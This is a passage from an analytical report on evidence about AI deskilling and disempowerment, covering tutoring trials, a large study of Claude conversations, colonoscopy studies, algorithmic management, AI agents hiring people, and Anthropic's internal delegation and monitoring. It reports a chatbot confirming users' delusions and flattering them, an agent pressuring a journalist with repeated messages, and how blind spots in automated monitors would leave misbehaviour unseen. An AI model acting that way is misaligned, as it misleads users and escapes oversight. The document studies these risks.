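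Longer trials have found smaller or less certain benefits. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The students practised mathematics with Khan Academy's online exercises and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coached them instead of giving answers. Their scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per term, much as they do with the same exercises and no AI. Most students hardly used the tutor, so they had much less than two years of learning from AI. The median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and mostly sent bare answers or clicked on suggested questions.

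Whether gains from using AI last may depend on how students practise afterwards. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had undergraduates attempt problems with AI before a lesson, then randomly assigned them to seven weeks of different kinds of AI-supported practice. They concluded that the early gains last only with suitably structured practice. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework still performed worse later on.

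Students who have not tried learning a topic with AI may overestimate how much it helps. In the Middlebury experiment, control students guessed that AI would have raised their score a week later by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was close.

### Losing a skill already held

Most of the harm in these trials was that people learned less, not that they lost skills they already had (deskilling). This is only indirect evidence of regression, though a profession could also lose a skill because its new members never learn it, as with the imaginary power grid whose new controllers had never run it by hand. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, points out that deskilling is the easier of the two to notice, because earlier assessments show what the person could once do.

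Liu and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing skills that people already had, since adults who pass a pretest on fractions know something about them. But people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the AI users probably did worse because they had missed the warm-up that the control group got from solving problems alone, or because they were less willing to make an effort.

Experiments with working professionals have mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which senior patent lawyers who had worked with an AI drafting assistant did better afterwards without it, while junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the AI's drafts. Shen and Tamkin cite another in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after it was taken away, so they lost no skill of their own. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*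 also cites a 2024 experiment that found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting gain. The most discussed evidence of loss comes from an observational study of colonoscopy, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls contested.

A randomised trial of deskilling over a whole career would be very hard to run. Some workers would have to do without AI for decades while their colleagues used it, and many would not comply. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second, despite stricter warnings. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer courses of AI use, but this is little evidence about the effects of twenty years of use.

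Even a very long trial would miss some effects on society, because comparing individuals within one society cannot measure a change that affects all of them. The control group would still have teachers who had learned without AI, and employers who expected people to be able to read a contract. If everybody used AI, schools might stop teaching some skills and employers might stop paying for them, which would affect even people who had never used it.

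These trials also do not show that any loss of skill is irreversible. To test that, researchers would have to take AI away and see whether people caught up with practice. A software company could do this on a small scale by having randomly chosen experienced programmers work without AI for two months and testing them every week. If their skills returned within a few weeks, the company would know roughly how much practice its programmers needed to stay able to work without AI. If their skills did not return, it would have a good reason to start regular practice before the company as a whole lost that ability.

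## What happens where AI is already in use

Records of ordinary AI use cover far more people than the trials do, and some concern skills that professionals had practised for years. But nobody randomly assigned these people to use AI, so the records are better evidence of what is happening than of why. Many of the records also come from the companies that sell the AI, because those companies hold the data.

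### Letting a chatbot judge

*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team wanted to know how often a conversation leaves people "situationally disempowered", which they define as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values.

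The study's example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting jobs above wildlife, although she cares more about wildlife. Or it might misstate her position in a comment it writes for her to the planners. She would be disempowered in all three cases, even though she could still have written the comment herself. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS device has lost a skill without being disempowered in this sense, so the study has little to do with regression.

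The research has more to do with domination, though only indirectly. On Pettit's account, misrepresenting someone's options interferes with them, so a company that could mislead its users whenever it liked would dominate them. The researchers measured how often users ended up misled or deferential, which can happen without domination, but not whether anyone has that power. The islanders whose electricity, payments and police all depend on one AI system are dominated even if they believe nothing false.

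The researchers could not read so many private conversations themselves, so they had AI models do it. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It rated potential because people rarely spell out their values to a chatbot, and then looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as regret. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

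| What the AI might distort | A severe case | Moderate or severe conversations analysed | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only its ethical guidance | 7,883 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life | 13,172 | 0.018% |

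About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorting beliefs. The researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each kind appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

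Claude agreed with users' existing suspicions more often than it made up false beliefs, which it rarely did. For example, it answered "CONFIRMED" to people who thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them. Most users who acted on a false belief kept believing it. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, sent them, and later told it "it wasn't me".

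A few users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The AI could not punish them for disobeying, and they could stop whenever they wanted, even though the relationship looks like domination. Stopping would be harder for the users who wrote that they could not get through a day without it. They depended on the service, so whoever could change or withdraw it had some power over them.

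To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps those for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before June, but the rise took several months, so the models cannot fully explain it. Nor can the fact that people were discussing personal subjects more often, because the rates also rose within those subjects. The users who gave ratings may also have changed. If better models made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people would have rated conversations to complain about them, and troubling personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the sample.

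Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, even when there were signs that they had come to believe something false. They did so far less often when a conversation had led to actions they regretted, presumably because by then they knew something had gone wrong. A company that trained its chatbot to earn good ratings might therefore make it more flattering without meaning to. The researchers also tested one of the "preference models" that Anthropic uses in training to predict which answers people will like. On 360 invented prompts, picking the answers it scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common.

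The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise. Opus 4.5 was within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Someone who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Severe cases are also rare, so even a small error rate could greatly inflate their number. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the severe cases of distorted belief. Other errors make the rates too low. The first model missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always tell it. Claude may also have the same blind spots as the copy it is rating, and so fail to detect that the copy has endorsed a delusion.

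### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can now scan the camera's video and draw a box around anything suspicious. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how having this help affects doctors' own detection skills. The study quickly became the standard example of deskilling by AI.

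Researchers looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI into routine practice but still did some colonoscopies without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of those done without AI (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards. The difference is six percentage points, with a margin of uncertainty from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers allowed for other differences they had measured. Park and colleagues treated this 21% relative decline as the loss after 12 weeks with AI, but it is an average over the three months.

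As in any before-and-after comparison, other things may have changed at the same time. The review mentions seasonal variation, longer-term trends and differences between the patients. Three months on either side is too short to rule these out. The review's search found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

A larger Norwegian study has since failed to find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

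| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither they nor the experienced doctors were detectably better or worse than before. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps less often than at the start, and three found them more often.

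The two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, which would make them unlikely to lose skill because of it. It did not improve their results, and some found its sound signal disturbing.

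The Norwegian study may also have missed a real loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning their job during the study, which lasted about two years for some of them, so ordinary improvement could have hidden any harm from the AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

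Results from other studies differ. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline during three years with AI, though learning over time could also explain that result. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that trainees who had started out with AI later did better colonoscopies than trainees who had not, but they compared only six doctors.

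If the Polish result is real, it is the mildest kind of regression, in which individuals lose skills they could probably recover with practice. It would still matter to patients, because a doctor may have to work without AI when the system is down. A hospital could check for the problem cheaply by having its doctors do a randomly chosen tenth of their colonoscopies without AI and tracking the results. This would also give the doctors practice.

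### Working under an algorithm

Software already directs many people's work. Delivery apps assign orders to couriers, set their pay and track them by satellite. Helm (2026) reports in the magazine of Germany's Institute for Employment Research that, in a survey of German couriers, nearly half of those who worked under such "algorithmic management" felt it kept them under surveillance.

Warehouses use similar systems. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told US labour officials that the company's software tracked each worker's speed and could issue warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. In roughly a year, Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity. The company said supervisors could overrule the software.

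Amazon's managers decided how fast these workers should work and used software to enforce that pace, and the company kept the profits. The workers are therefore serving the company's ends, not a machine's. A worker who wants a slower pace has to persuade Amazon, just as a factory worker in 1920 had to persuade the owner. The software makes the owner's power easier to use, since a foreman could not time every movement of a thousand people. It also makes that power harder to contest, because the supervisor on the spot may not know how the software reached its decision.

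Whether the workers are in servitude depends on whether they can quit, and many evidently can. Before the pandemic, turnover among Amazon's hourly workers in the United States was about 150% a year. Being able to quit protects workers less where every local employer uses the same kind of software, and even less if they are migrants whose right to stay depends on their job.

Domination better describes what many of these workers face, and governments have begun to restrain it. A European Union directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. That gives the worker somebody to argue with, although it will help little if the human approves whatever the software recommends.

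### When an AI agent does the hiring

In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for jobs that require a body. An agent can search profiles by skill, place and price, post a task, and pay when the person has done it. This is closer to the AI-directed labour that Davidson and Hadshar described, and would be a natural place to look for early signs of servitude.

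RentAHuman reported 539,000 workers two weeks after it opened, and its page *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. But creating a profile takes little effort, and independent researchers have found far less work than workers. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected every public listing they could find on February 20, 2026. The 303 listings had places for 12,049 people, but employers had filled only about 295 of those places. People had sent in 50,953 applications, more than 170 for each place filled. Half the listings paid $25 or less per person.

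By May 31 the market had grown but was still small. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected 981 listings, of which 779 advertised a real task. Employers had already cancelled more than half of those 779. Two rival sites had one listing in total.

Most of the employers seem to be human. Of the 779 tasks, 676 labelled the employer as human and 72 as an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only 20 account names. Nobody outside the company can verify the labels, and the February data suggest that they are unreliable. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for software, yet all 99 labelled the employer as human. A person may still be behind such a listing. In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

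A job that appears to come from an AI can come from a person. In October, an artist named Peter Weiler, who wanted to try out the site, paid someone $70 to stand in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job".

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent that hires a person is usually working for a company or a developer. An agent called Adi offered the journalist Reece Rogers $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic as publicity for an AI startup. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that when he hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours. The startup would have got the publicity, and its staff could have told Adi to stop. Rogers turned the job down and earned nothing in two days on the site.

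The clearest beneficiaries may be companies that want to rely on fewer people. In a post on the website of its investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman describes collecting data for AI and robotics companies, including recordings of household chores for training robots. People who film themselves folding laundry are helping to shorten the time during which machines need people for physical tasks.

People apply for these jobs and can ignore any offer, so this is not servitude. But three features of the market would be more worrying if many people came to depend on it for a living. There are so many applicants for each place that workers have almost no bargaining power. Workers also cannot tell whether their employer is a person, a company or an unattended program, so they may not know whom to complain to or sue. And employers ask a lot of workers for small sums. About 31% of the tasks that YeckehZaare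 studied required workers to prove who they were, and 19% required them to report back or be available on several occasions.

### What Anthropic still decides for itself

AI companies have probably delegated more of their work to AI than anyone else. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gave an earlier figure of 80%.

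The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much control people have given up. An engineer who specifies exactly what a program should do, and rejects versions that fall short, still makes the decisions even if AI writes all the code. In September, Anthropic tried to measure something closer to decisions in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, which Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

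The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explained how Anthropic measured how much of its internal AI research and development Claude leads. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, at which the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it entirely on its own.

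The estimate is Claude's assessment of its own importance, and sorting the tasks takes considerable judgement. The change since February is more informative than the August figure itself, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way. Even if the true August figure were half as large, delegation would have grown more than tenfold in six months.

Automated monitors check each action before an agent carries it out. In August, agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitors blocked more than 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Other monitors go through finished work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. People review only the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000. Engineers presumably also check Claude's work as they use it, but those checks aren't counted here.

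This arrangement avoids part of the problem Bainbridge described, because nobody has to watch a screen where almost nothing happens. But it makes the reviewers dependent on the monitors. If the monitors miss a kind of misbehaviour, no person will see it, however attentive the reviewers are.

People at these companies still make the largest decisions. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing, and decide whether to scale up a system, pause it or release it. Anyone who keeps those powers can still change course, even if AI does all the work between those decisions. But people need to understand the work to use those powers well, and in Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who had an AI assistant learned less about the code they were using.

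People may delegate their judgement next. The Next Web describes an internal experiment at Anthropic that compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. If an AI's suggestions about priorities are usually good, researchers will have less and less reason to question them. Eventually they could be approving every decision without making any themselves, much like the British king whom Kulveit described.

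These figures don't establish that Anthropic has become dependent on Claude. Establishing that would require knowing how well its engineers could work without Claude and how far the company would fall behind its rivals while they did. Anthropic has published neither. It could measure the first by having a few teams work without Claude for a month. This would be expensive, but it would also show whether their skills had declined.

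Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Anthropic may well be right about that, but the public has to take an important part of the argument on trust. This bears on domination more directly than the number of lines of code Claude writes, because people cannot contest decisions about the pace of AI development if they cannot see the evidence behind them. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations lasting access to its systems, which would help if they could publish what they found.

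Delegation is common outside the AI companies too. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people handed over consequential tasks in more than half of the roughly 250,000 Claude conversations studied. How worrying this is depends on what counts as consequential. A small business owner who has Claude draft a contract has delegated something important, but can still read it before signing.

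### What people expect

Surveys about AI's effects on human abilities and control measure only what people expect. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults, and 53% thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% thought it would make them better. Half expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% expected an improvement. They were more evenly divided about solving problems, with 38% expecting people to get worse and 29% better.

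Elon University in North Carolina put similar questions to about 300 technology experts for its 2025 report *Being Human in 2035*. More of them expected harm than benefit by 2035 for nine of twelve human traits, including empathy, the sense of agency and the willingness to think deeply. The exceptions were curiosity, problem-solving and creativity. The experts and the public disagreed about creativity.

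Pew and Elon University had surveyed 540 experts earlier, in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Of these, 56% said that the machines of 2035 would not be designed to let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions in their lives, while 44% said they would.

The experts in both Elon surveys chose to answer an invitation, so they may not be typical of their fields. Expertise in technology also doesn't make someone good at predicting what will happen to empathy. Pew's sample represents American adults, but most of them have no special knowledge of the subject, and some were probably repeating what they had read. These expectations could still affect what happens. If resistance to AI is most effective early, it matters that so many people were already worried in 2025.
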